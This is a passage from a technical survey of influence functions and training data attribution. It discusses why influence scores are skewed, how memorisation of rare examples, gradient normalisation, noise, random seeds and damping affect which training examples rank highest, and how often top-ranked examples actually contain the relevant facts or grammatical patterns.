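A neural network's influence function is also a product, and one of its factors is the training example's gradient. That gradient is the product of the error in the model's output and the sensitivity of that output to each parameter. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the correct label, the error in the correct label's output is one minus the probability the model gives that label. An example whose label gets a probability of 0.999 has an error of 0.001. At a probability of 0.5, the error is 500 times as large, and so is the gradient if the sensitivities are equal.

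Most examples end up in the well-fitted group. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, start from the observation that training spends most of its computation on examples the network already handles properly. They save time by concentrating on examples with large gradients. For influence scores, it means a great many values near zero and a minority that are much larger. (A large gradient can also be a nuisance, since it can put the same example near the top for unrelated queries.)

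It is less clear whether gradients themselves have power-law tails. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) cites earlier observations that gradient norms in large networks follow a power law during training. But *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports strong evidence that gradient noise, the random difference between the gradient of a small batch and that of the whole training set, has light tails at the beginning, middle and end of training. Influence scores depend on the gradients of single examples in a finished model, and neither finding settles whether those have power-law tails. Averaging over a batch can hide a few extreme gradients.

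The inverse curvature also makes scores vary, because it enlarges the parts of a gradient that lie along directions few training examples use. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues found in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) that language models rely on such directions to recite memorised text. Each memorised passage has sharp curvature in a different direction, so these directions look flat when curvature is averaged over the data, while directions that many examples share keep a moderate curvature.

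Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly memorised and ordinary text activated different directions in a model with 7 billion parameters. In one layer, memorised text activated the half of the directions with the lowest curvature 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the tenth with the highest curvature 26% more strongly. They measured curvature with K-FAC, a simpler version of the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used for influence functions. They didn't compute influence scores, but their result suggests that the inverse curvature enlarges the parts of a gradient that are specific to one passage.

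These enlarged parts seem to help predict the results of retraining. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) restricted influence functions to high-curvature directions in two small image-classification tasks, and the scores predicted those results less well. The experiment used a damping term of 0.0001, so the formula could enlarge any direction by at most a factor of 10,000. A larger damping term would lower this limit and probably make the scores less uneven.

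### How much skew arises with no unusual data

Influence scores would be somewhat unequal even if every example came from the same well-behaved distribution. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) calculates how unequal they would be for regressions where the number of features is comparable to the number of data points. It scores each point by the squared distance the coefficients move when that point is deleted.

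With squared loss and normally distributed inputs and label noise, these scores follow a scaled chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a single normal variable. This happens because random inputs with thousands of independent features all have nearly the same length, so every point has about the same leverage. Only the residual varies, and the score is proportional to its square.

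The scale of the scores depends on the model's test error, but the share of the total that comes from the highest-scoring points doesn't. The top 1% of points account for about 8.5% of the total, and the top 0.1% for about 1.3%. Cui's simulations of logistic regression also produced many low scores and a rapidly falling tail. In those simulations, points near the boundary between the two classes had the most influence on average, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an example is strange.

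This benchmark applies only to squared scores. In the malware data, the top 0.1% of files held 6.3% of the total Cook's distance, about five times the benchmark. Cook's distance isn't quite the same as Cui's score, but in Cui's setting their distributions would have nearly the same shape because leverage hardly varies. The malware scores are therefore more concentrated than they would be if the data were well-behaved.

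The language-model scores are unsquared and refer to one query at a time, so they need a different benchmark. If inputs and errors again follow bell curves, with many more data points than features, a single-query score is the product of two independent bell-curve quantities, the residual and the input's component in one fixed direction. Top shares for this product are easy to calculate.

| Quantity | Well-behaved data | Real data |
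|---|---|---|
| Share of squared scores held by the top 0.1% | 1.3% | 6.3% (Wojnowicz and colleagues) |
| Share of positive single-query influence held by the top 1% | 12% | 12–52% (Grosse and colleagues) |
| Share of positive single-query influence held by the top 5% | 39% | about 20% (Ruis and colleagues) |
| Highest score divided by the 500th highest, among 5 million | just under 2 | about 9 (Ruis and colleagues) |

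The second and third rows count the top 1% and 5% of all examples, whether their scores are positive or negative. If the percentages referred only to examples with positive scores, the benchmarks would be about 7% and 24%.

By this measure, the lowest top share that Grosse and colleagues found is about what ordinary multiplication would produce, while the highest is more than four times as large. In Ruis and colleagues' data, the top 5% held less than the benchmark share, yet the highest-ranked document scored much further above the 500th than the benchmark predicts. The unusual concentration is at the very top of the ranking, so the top 5% share doesn't show it.

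### Why rare examples matter

Real data contain many typical examples and only a few of each unusual kind. A collection of bird photographs, for example, has many pictures of common species in ordinary poses and a few of each rare species, or of common species at odd angles. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model must rely heavily on individual examples to be accurate on such data.

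Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different kinds of bird photograph. Some are common, but there are so many rare ones that together they make up a substantial part of the data. A training set of $n$ examples will then include many subpopulations with only one example each. If the model can't work out the label of one of these examples from the rest of the data, it has to memorise the label to get it right.

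Memorising the label of a one-off example is worthwhile if its subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all the data, because similar cases will probably come up again, but nearly worthless if the subpopulation is far rarer. A training algorithm that has seen only one example from each subpopulation has no way to distinguish these cases, so it has to memorise the useless examples to get the useful ones. It also has to memorise some wrong labels. The model can learn to ignore a wrong label in a large subpopulation because it conflicts with many correct ones, but nothing else in the data contradicts a wrong label on a one-off example.

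Feldman puts a price on refusing to memorise. Each single example that the model fails to fit raises its expected error by at least

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. This is the frequency one should expect of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in the training data.

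Suppose there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, and that frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common subpopulation is a tenth as frequent as the most common. Then $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A model that fits none of these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible. Feldman gives the best possible error rate as around 15% for ten equally common classes.

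Feldman's theory is about accuracy, but it also implies that influence should be uneven. Deleting one of a hundred similar examples that support a prediction changes very little, while deleting the only example that supports it can change the answer completely. The theory doesn't predict a particular tail index or top share, because these also depend on how the score measures influence.

Gradient-based scores can underrate memorised examples. A network that has memorised a rare example fits it well, so the example's gradient at the end of training can be as small as that of an easy one. In linear regression, the exact formula for the effect of removing a point corrects for this by dividing by one minus the leverage, which is close to 1 for a point that the model fits only by memorising it. Ordinary influence functions leave out this division, so they can give a low score to an example whose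 removal would matter a great deal. Retraining is therefore the safer way to test the theory.

### Testing the theory by retraining

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They defined the influence of training example $i$ on a test example $(x',y')$ as

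$$\Pr[\text{model trained with } i \text{ predicts } y'] - \Pr[\text{model trained without } i \text{ predicts } y'].$$

The probabilities allow for the randomness of training. An example's memorisation score is the same quantity with the example itself as the test example, so it is a form of self-influence. A score near 1 means the model almost always gets the example right if it was in the training set and almost always gets it wrong otherwise.

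Feldman and Zhang estimated these differences by training many models, each on a random 70% of the data. They used 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the other two collections. For every training image, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. These estimates describe the effect of adding an image to a random 70% of the data, not to the full training set.

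They then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| As a share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
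| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Of the five million pairs of training and test images from the same class in CIFAR-100, only about one in 5,000 passed both thresholds. Most of the affected test images depended strongly on a single training image, as the theory predicts. Few pairs passed in MNIST, which also fits the theory, since its digits vary little and each digit has thousands of training examples.

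Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. This accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost, so the removal had little effect on accuracy for the other test images.

Memorisation was much more common than strong influence on other images. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them strongly influenced any test image. The other 17,000 or so could still have many effects too weak to pass the threshold for strong influence. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, also says that the model is likely to memorise every example from the tail, but that some of these examples have no significant effect on any test example.

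Some of the strongest pairs reflect how people collected the data. Pairs with influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but such pairs made up less than a fifth of the total. The images in the rest usually looked very similar but didn't come from the same series, so duplicates explain only part of the result.

Feldman and Zhang also tried training the network once on all the data, then retraining only its last layer on each random subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 memorised images instead of 18,099. It also found 457 high-influence pairs, but most had no visible similarity. The earlier layers had already learned to place the memorised images near others with the same label, so the last layer had almost nothing left to memorise. Scores that use only a network's last layer may miss rare examples for the same reason.

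### Doubts about the theory

The experiments support Feldman's account for these image collections, but they covered only helpful examples. Each pair had to share a class and have a positive influence, so the results don't explain why some examples score as extremely harmful. The theory also doesn't apply directly to language models, which produce long texts and have no fixed set of classes. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extends the tests to language tasks, but it measures memorisation with influence functions, so the small gradients of well-fitted examples may affect its scores.

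The argument also depends on most labels being correct. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that memorising can make a model worse when many labels are wrong, and questions how closely the theory's settings resemble typical datasets. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, describe how memorising can also do harm when a network learns a misleading shortcut that works for most of the data, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, and memorises the exceptions. Once the training loss reaches zero, nothing in training pushes the network to learn anything better. The exceptions would then have high memorisation scores without helping the model with new cases. By contrast, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can handle new combinations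 of features by combining those it memorised from different rare examples.

Whether an example is rare depends on what else is in the training set. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) measured how easily an attacker can tell whether a given image was in the training set, which is easiest for outliers that the model has memorised. They removed the 5,000 most exposed images from CIFAR-10, a tenth of the training set, and trained new models on the rest. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack had originally detected 1.5% of all the training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 they kept. They expected the 0.1% figure to hold after the removal, but it rose to 0.6%.

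When Carlini and colleagues removed the 5,000 most memorised images from a training set, some images that had been safe became exposed. Removing 5,000 random images had no such effect, and the result persisted after they removed duplicates. Their preferred explanation is that ordinary images become outliers once the more extreme ones are gone. An image of an unusual bird may be unremarkable while three similar ones are in the data, but hard to predict without them. A list of the most memorised examples is therefore specific to its training set, and deleting the top examples can change which others belong on it.

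### Which examples training favours

Rarity alone doesn't determine how strongly an example shapes a model. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) found that memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 didn't correlate with scores based on gradient size early in training, or with how often the network forgot an example after learning it. Examples with large early gradients seem to be different from those the network memorises.

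*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) studied small groups of images that pull a network in opposite directions. In CIFAR-10, a bright blue sky usually indicates a plane. Strengthening this association lowers the loss on planes against the sky but raises it by a similar amount on other objects against the sky. Images in these groups had far larger gradients and curvature than randomly chosen ones. Opposing groups may help explain why a ranking can have extreme scores at both ends. If the query is a plane against the sky, similar planes should be helpful and birds against the same sky harmful.

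*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) tested which groups of examples benefit from training with large steps. With a fixed step size, the sharpest curvature of the loss often rises until training is almost unstable, a condition called the edge of stability. Kwag and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks until it reached this point. They then made two copies of the network and halved the step size for one, which moved it away from the edge.

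The copy that stayed at the edge of stability learned mislabelled images and images with unusual inputs faster, but learned typical images and those near the class boundary more slowly. A group benefited only if its gradient pointed along the direction of sharpest curvature and stayed large. The unusual images lost most of their advantage when Kwag and colleagues moved them the same distance from the typical ones but each in a different random direction. These unusual images were artificial, but natural images far from their class average also tended to align with the sharpest direction at the edge of stability (rank correlation 0.39).

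The loss function also affected which images scored highest. With squared error, the unusual images kept their large gradients and had the highest scores. With cross-entropy, their gradients shrank once the network had learned them, and the mislabelled images scored highest instead. The result also depended on the data. For cats and dogs, which are harder to tell apart, the images near the class boundary scored highest.

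These experiments used small networks and computed each step from the whole training set, and the effect weakened as the number of classes grew. They also measured how fast the network learned each group, not how much the group influenced other predictions. An example that dominates training in this way could rank high under TracIn, which has no curvature matrix, but much lower under an influence function, because dividing by the curvature shrinks gradients most in the sharpest directions.

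## High scores that reflect noise or large gradients

A training example can reach the top of a ranking for reasons unrelated to the query. A very large gradient gives it a high score for almost any query, and among millions of scores, some are high by chance. People who read only the top ten see these examples mixed in with the ones that matter.

### Examples that score high for every query

If a training example's gradient becomes ten times as large without changing direction, its influence score becomes ten times as large for every query. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how often this ranks the same examples first. They trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, then found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. Only 2,704 different digit images and 2,279 different photographs ranked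 first. The models also fitted these images poorly, giving their labels average probabilities of only 17% and 43%.

Another of their models predicted the language of a surname. When it classified "Vasyukov" as Russian, the most helpful training examples were Russian names that it mistook for Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai. Names like these would push the model strongly towards "Russian" for many other Russian names too, so they explain little about this particular prediction.

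RelatIF divides each score by the example's overall effect on the model. It asks which example could change the query most if the total change to the model had to stay below a fixed limit. An example with a large overall effect reaches the limit after a small change in its weight, so its score shrinks in proportion. There are two versions:

$$\frac{s(z)}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\rVert} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{s(z)}{\sqrt{\nabla L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)}}.$$

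The left version limits how far the parameters move, and the right one limits how much the model's predictions change. The denominator on the right is the square root of the example's self-influence. (Strictly, the right version uses the Fisher information, a close relative of the curvature matrix.)

Dividing this way can reverse the order of two examples. Suppose a model has two parameters and a curvature of 1 in every direction, so that both versions give the same result. Example A moves the parameters by (3, 4), a distance of 5, and example B moves them by (2, 0), a distance of 2. Query 1 depends only on the first parameter and query 2 only on the second.

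| | Query 1, score | Query 1, normalised | Query 2, score | Query 2, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 3 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Example B | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

A ranks first for both queries without normalisation. Normalising moves B into first place for query 1, because B's gradient lies entirely in the direction that matters for that query.

In the image experiments, both versions raised the number of different top examples above 8,000, and the models gave these examples average probabilities above 90%. For "Vasyukov", the new top examples were names such as Gasyukov and Tsarakov.

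The top examples in the ordinary ranking did affect the query, though. Barshan and colleagues deleted the top example for each of 100 test digits and retrained. The test digit's loss changed by 0.011 on average with the ordinary ranking and by about 0.0085 with the normalised ones, a difference within the margin of error. But deleting the ordinary ranking's choices moved the parameters about ten times as far. An example with a large gradient can therefore have a real effect on the query while having similar effects on much else. Such an example may well be worth seeing in a search for bad data, but probably not when trying to understand one prediction.

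### Normalisation in language models, and what it costs

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, built normalisation into TrackStar, a method that searched all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training data. TrackStar adjusts every gradient for curvature, scales it to length 1, and takes the dot product of the query's gradient $g_q$ with the training example's gradient $g_z$:

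$$\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}, \qquad G(z)=H^{-1/2}g_z .$$

The result is a cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two adjusted gradients. The query's length is the same for every training example, so the ranking matches the one from RelatIF's right-hand formula. (In practice TrackStar also compresses the gradients and uses an approximate curvature matrix.)

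Some examples still recurred across queries after normalising. Chang and colleagues found many passages that mainly matched the wording of their question template. They dealt with this by estimating the curvature mostly from the queries, which shrinks the parts of the gradient that all the queries share.

There is also evidence that normalising gradients improves predictions of what happens after retraining. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They deleted the top-ranked training images, retrained, and checked whether the generated pictures changed more than after random deletions. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than random and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.84 with normalised gradients and 0.78 without.

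However, normalisation favours very short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia and looked for the sentences that had taught it particular facts. Of the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact, 22% on average were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of the fragments named a correct person or place, but a date and a city are poor evidence for a fact. They attribute the fragments' high ranks to normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight in a short text.

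For a rough calculation, suppose every token contributes a gradient of the same size, the contributions point in unrelated directions, and only one token is relevant to the query. A text with $T$ tokens then has a gradient of length proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, so its normalised score is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. A six-token fragment scores twice as high as a 24-token sentence that contains the same relevant token, although their unnormalised scores are equal.

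Leaving the gradients unnormalised instead favours long passages. Longer passages tend to have larger gradients, as Chang and colleagues note, so they are more likely to score high through accidental overlap with the query. The length of the top-ranked texts is worth checking whether or not the gradients are normalised.

### Influence that sits on a few tokens

A sequence's score is the sum of contributions from its tokens. Grosse and colleagues found that sequences whose influence sat on a handful of tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. They flagged these with a ratio of two norms. If $c_t$ is the contribution of token $t$, the ratio is

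$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t c_t^2}}{\sum_t |c_t|}.$$

The ratio equals 1 when a single token accounts for all the influence, and about 0.04 when all 512 tokens of a sequence contribute equally. Grosse and colleagues flagged sequences with a ratio above 2/3. The ratio is 0.71 when two tokens share the influence equally and 0.58 when three do, so the filter catches sequences in which one or two tokens dominate.

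They left open whether these sequences' high scores were errors. An approximation that goes wrong for one unusual token could produce this pattern, but so could real influence. If the query depends on a rare name, a passage that mentions the name once may have taught the model something about it, and nearly all of that passage's influence would come from the name. Discarding every flagged sequence could therefore remove some of the most relevant ones, so it seems safer to keep all the flagged sequences in a separate list.

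### The largest of many noisy scores

Even if a method is right on average, picking the highest scores favours overestimates. Suppose 10,000 examples have no effect on the query, and each score is pure noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The largest score will be about 3.85 on average, and the top ten will average about 3.4. With 5 million examples, the largest score will be about 5.2 on average. Any of these scores would look striking if only that example had been scored.

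Noise inflates the highest scores even when the training examples have real effects. If the true effects, like the noise, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 10,000 scores will be about 5.4, and on average only half of that will be real. The highest scores are more reliable when the true effects have a heavy tail and the noise doesn't, because noise alone then rarely produces scores that high.

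But the noise may have a heavy tail too, since a large gradient enlarges the random part of a score along with the rest. Suppose 9,900 examples have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 100 have noise five times as large. The ten highest scores will almost certainly all come from those 100, even if no example has any effect. A few very high scores therefore aren't enough to show that a few examples matter greatly.

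A larger pool of candidates also makes it harder for the right example to rank first. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an earlier gradient method, on finding sentences that state a given fact. They scored it by the reciprocal of the rank of the first correct sentence, which is 1 for first place and 0.1 for tenth. TRAK averaged 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per query, but 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the kind of gradient TRAK uses and its lack of normalisation, though both evidently lowered the score much less in the small pool.

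### Random seeds, data order and damping

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much of an influence ranking stays the same when the training run changes. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images, and scored every training image's influence on each of 200 test images. Then they changed the initial parameters, the order of the data or the batch size (the number of images per training step), and compared the top tenth of each ranking before and after. Two random rankings would share 10% of their top tenths on average.

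| Method | New initial parameters | New data order | New batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without each image | 19% | 17% | 27% |
| Influence functions | 26% | 33% | 30% |
| TracIn with saved checkpoints | 56% | 79% | 75% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 55% | 71% | 72% |

In a second experiment, with handwritten letters, the overlap for retraining was 10–13%, hardly better than chance. K and Søgaard therefore argue that retraining, which the other methods are supposed to approximate, can't serve as the standard for judging them.

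Across the whole training set, influence-function scores from different runs had almost no correlation, yet the top tenths overlapped about three times as much as chance would predict. This may be because the same images have large gradients in every run but their scores change sign. Such an image would be among the most helpful in one run and the most harmful in another, which would raise the overlap without raising the correlation.

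The tasks were easy, and the networks classified 95–100% of the test images correctly. Deleting one image in a thousand probably had too little effect for the scores to agree much. Larger effects should be more stable.

A stable ranking can also be poor. K and Søgaard found that three of the most stable methods, including cosine similarity, were the worst at finding training data that someone had deliberately tampered with. Averaging scores over several model states made the rankings more stable and improved detection on at least one of their two datasets.

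Influence functions are also sensitive to the damping term. K and Søgaard found that small changes to it changed scores a lot, and they credit Basu, Pope and Feizi with studying this earlier. In a direction with curvature $h$, the formula multiplies the gradient by $1/(h+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the damping. If $h$ is 0.0001, raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts this factor from 909 to 99. If $h$ is 1, the factor falls by only about 1%. More damping therefore shrinks scores most for examples whose gradients lie mainly in flat directions, which can reorder the list even though the model and the data haven't changed.

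### Influence as a shift in a distribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the randomness as part of what influence means. Training on the same data with different seeds gives a whole distribution of models, and removing an example changes that distribution. They define the example's influence as

$$\Delta\bigl(P_{\text{with } z},\;P_{\text{without } z}\bigr),$$

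where the two distributions describe the query's measurement over many training runs and $\Delta$ is some measure of the difference between them. It can be the difference in averages, which is the usual leave-one-out effect averaged over seeds. It can also be the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

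How influence is measured can change which example ranks first. In a small regression by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs, and that point had the greatest influence by Wasserstein distance. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to pick examples whose removal should reduce this variance, and retraining without those examples did reduce it.

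Influence functions can estimate such changes because their scores differ from run to run. If removing $z$ changes the measurement $f$ by $-s(z)/n$ in each run, the average changes by minus the mean score divided by $n$, and the variance changes by approximately

$$-\frac{2}{n}\,\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(f,\,s(z)\bigr).$$

An example with an average score of zero can still matter if its score is positive in the runs where $f$ is high and negative where $f$ is low. Removing it would make the runs more alike. In a ranking from a single model, it would appear helpful or harmful depending on the seed.

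Mlodozeniec and colleagues disagree with K and Søgaard about retraining. They regard leave-one-out effects as noisy but still meaningful, because deleting one example barely changes the distribution of results across runs, so it takes many runs to see the difference. If a deletion shifts the average by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, for example, detecting the shift with 80% reliability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 1,600 runs with the example and 1,600 without it. Comparing two single runs gives almost no information about an effect that small, so the low overlap between retrained rankings is roughly what one should expect.

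They also prove that, as training continues, a run's sensitivity to one example's weight approaches the value given by the influence-function formula, except for a component in perfectly flat directions. The proof assumes that the run settles at a minimum and that the step sizes shrink, but it doesn't require a bowl-shaped loss. A score that is accurate for one run can therefore still be a poor estimate of the example's influence in another.

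### Agreement between methods

Several methods may rank the same example highly only because it resembles the query, so a shared top rank is not necessarily a reason to trust the example more. Liu and colleagues compared their gradient-based rankings with those from CLIP and DINO, two general-purpose image encoders that measure visual similarity and use no information about the diffusion model. Every method returned skateboarding scenes for a generated picture of skateboarding, and all but one returned mainly cars for a generated car.

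These are only single queries, but they show that a method can produce a sensible-looking list even if it can't detect what the model learned from. In the retraining test, the encoders scored about 0.6 on two of the three datasets, while the main gradient method scored 0.84 and 0.89. On the third, a set of captioned photographs, the encoders roughly matched two older gradient methods. Visual similarity can therefore be a fair guide to influence on some data, but readers can't tell when it is by looking at the top of the list.

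The bottoms of the rankings differed more. CLIP ranked posters full of text last, and DINO ranked animals last for the car and displays of food last for the skateboarding scene. The main gradient method ranked faint or sparse images last, such as line drawings and dim night scenes. Its scores are squares and can't be negative, so these images had the least estimated effect and were not the most harmful ones.

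Schoenegger and Roth scored 1,000 random documents with each of 35 fine-tuned language models. They compared whole rankings and also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right. Only methods of the same family, such as two gradient methods, regularly got more than 75% right. Across families, only keyword methods and text-embedding methods predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy.

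Some gradient methods predicted the pairs well even though their average rank correlation was close to zero. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of documents. But their test fits a separate predictor for each query, and the predictor can learn that a high score from one method goes with a *low* score from the other. An accuracy of 75% is consistent with a Kendall rank correlation of either +0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is near zero, the methods probably order the documents the same way for some queries and the opposite way for others. They would then pick out many of the same extreme documents but disagree about which are helpful and which are harmful.

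Different methods can also make the same mistake. Schoenegger and Roth found that gradients, internal model states and text embeddings often grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the topics are unrelated. If all three methods return such a document, they may just be responding to the same kind of stock reply.

### Checks on a top-ranked example

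The easiest check is to rank the same training data for several unrelated queries. An example near the top of every list has a large gradient or matches something the queries share, such as a template. Normalising the scores should lower its rank if the cause is a large gradient, but may not if the cause is a shared feature.

A contrast between two completions helps with shared wording. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract an example's score for an incorrect sentence from its score for a nearly identical correct one:

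$$s(z;\text{correct}) - s(z;\text{incorrect}).$$

The influence on what the two sentences share largely cancels, leaving the influence on the difference between them. For some of the grammatical rules studied, the ranking for the correct sentence alone wasn't enough to find the relevant training data. But a large gradient also enlarges the contrast, so this check works best with normalised scores.

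To check whether high scores are due to chance, a researcher can pick the top examples using one model and then score them again with models trained from other seeds. The selection doesn't inflate the new scores, because the new models weren't used to make it. Scores that stay high and keep their sign are much more likely to reflect real influence. Repeating the calculation with a few damping values shows which scores depend on that setting.

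Changing the seed won't reveal a bias that every run shares. To detect one, it helps to check the length of the top-ranked texts, how many tokens the influence comes from, and what a simple keyword or similarity search returns for the same query. If the simple search returns the same list, the influence scores add little evidence that the model learned from those examples in particular.

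## What the most helpful and most harmful examples turn out to be

An example can pass all of these checks and still not contain what the reader expected. People usually read the top-ranked examples hoping to find text that states the fact in question or shows the pattern the model has learned. To test how often they find it, researchers need to know in advance which training examples contain the fact or pattern.

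### Splitting a corpus by what it contains

Sindlinger and colleagues did this for four grammatical patterns, using small GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each pattern, they used a parser to find the sentences containing it. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences, then tested both on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow the rule. They used a pair as a query only if the full model preferred the correct sentence and the other model didn't, which suggests that the removed sentences made the difference. For words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, removing the sentences cut the largest model's accuracy from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

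They then scored 5 million training sentences and counted how many of the top ten for each query contained the pattern. They did the same for facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and trained an extra model on Wikipedia for this purpose. A sentence counted as a match if it named both entities, even if it didn't state the fact.

| Pattern or fact | Correct sentence (incorrect version) | Matches in the top ten, at most |
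|---|---|---|
| Quantifier after "there" | There are few cars (There are all cars) | 86% |
| Wh-island | Which girls ran? (Which ran girls?) | 51% |
| Negative polarity item | I'm not playing anymore (I'm playing anymore) | 51% |
| Reflexive pronoun | The boy hurt himself (The boy hurt herself) | 30% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | Paris is in France (Paris is in Germany) | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France (Paris is in Germany) | 26% |

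Even the lowest of these figures is far above chance. If 100 of the 5 million sentences name both entities, random picks would match 0.002% of the time, and 26% is about 13,000 times that rate. But most of the top ten sentences for a fact usually don't mention both entities.

The figures come from contrasting the correct sentence with the incorrect one. This contrast was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items, but people tracing an ordinary output often have no such pair. High precision also doesn't show that the model needed the sentences. The pattern with "there" had the highest precision, yet the larger models still handled it well after training without the sentences that the filter caught, though Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that it missed some.

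They compared the influence rankings with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on wh-islands, and did worse on everything else. Its success with reflexives is unsurprising, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun, so contrasting them amounts to searching for "himself". For facts, the contrast leaves only the answer, such as "France" rather than "Germany", so a sentence about France that never mentions Paris scores about as well as one that mentions both. BM25 improved substantially on facts when it searched for the correct sentence alone.

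### Indirect evidence

In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences K-FAC found for a fact named only one of its two entities, and 19% named both. K-FAC did slightly worse on facts than TrackStar. Some of the remaining sentences stated the same relation with a different answer, such as "capital of" with Germany in place of France, or contained the relation but neither entity. Very short texts also ranked high because of normalisation.

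Most of the grammatical misses were also related to the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee" links a boy to a masculine pronoun, which could help a model choose "himself" over "herself", even though the sentence has no reflexive. For negative polarity items, many of the misses had either a negation or the item, but not both. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore read many of the misses as indirect evidence.

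This reading is plausible, but they chose the partial cues after looking at the retrieved sentences, and negations and pronouns are common in any text. So the share of partial matches means little without a comparison with random sentences. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 15 grammatical patterns, using about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. Sentences that contained the pattern made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most helpful, and less than 19% for all but one of the patterns. The 60,000 most helpful sentences without the pattern met some of its structural conditions at 4.7 times the rate of random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency (the median across patterns).

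Shared vocabulary explains little of this, because the wording of the indirect sentences was only 15–33% more similar to the queries than that of the random ones. Retraining without the indirect sentences also lowered accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points more than retraining without the random ones, so they seem to matter, at least as a group. However, some of the indirect sentences do contain the tested construction, because for plurals, passives and determiner-noun agreement, the filter caught it only when it used the test's own words.

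### Stating a fact and teaching it

Indirect evidence also appears in much larger models. Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 of their 5 million documents for the answers to their queries. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% for the 35-billion-parameter one. The larger model was asked more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened, which may explain its lower figure.

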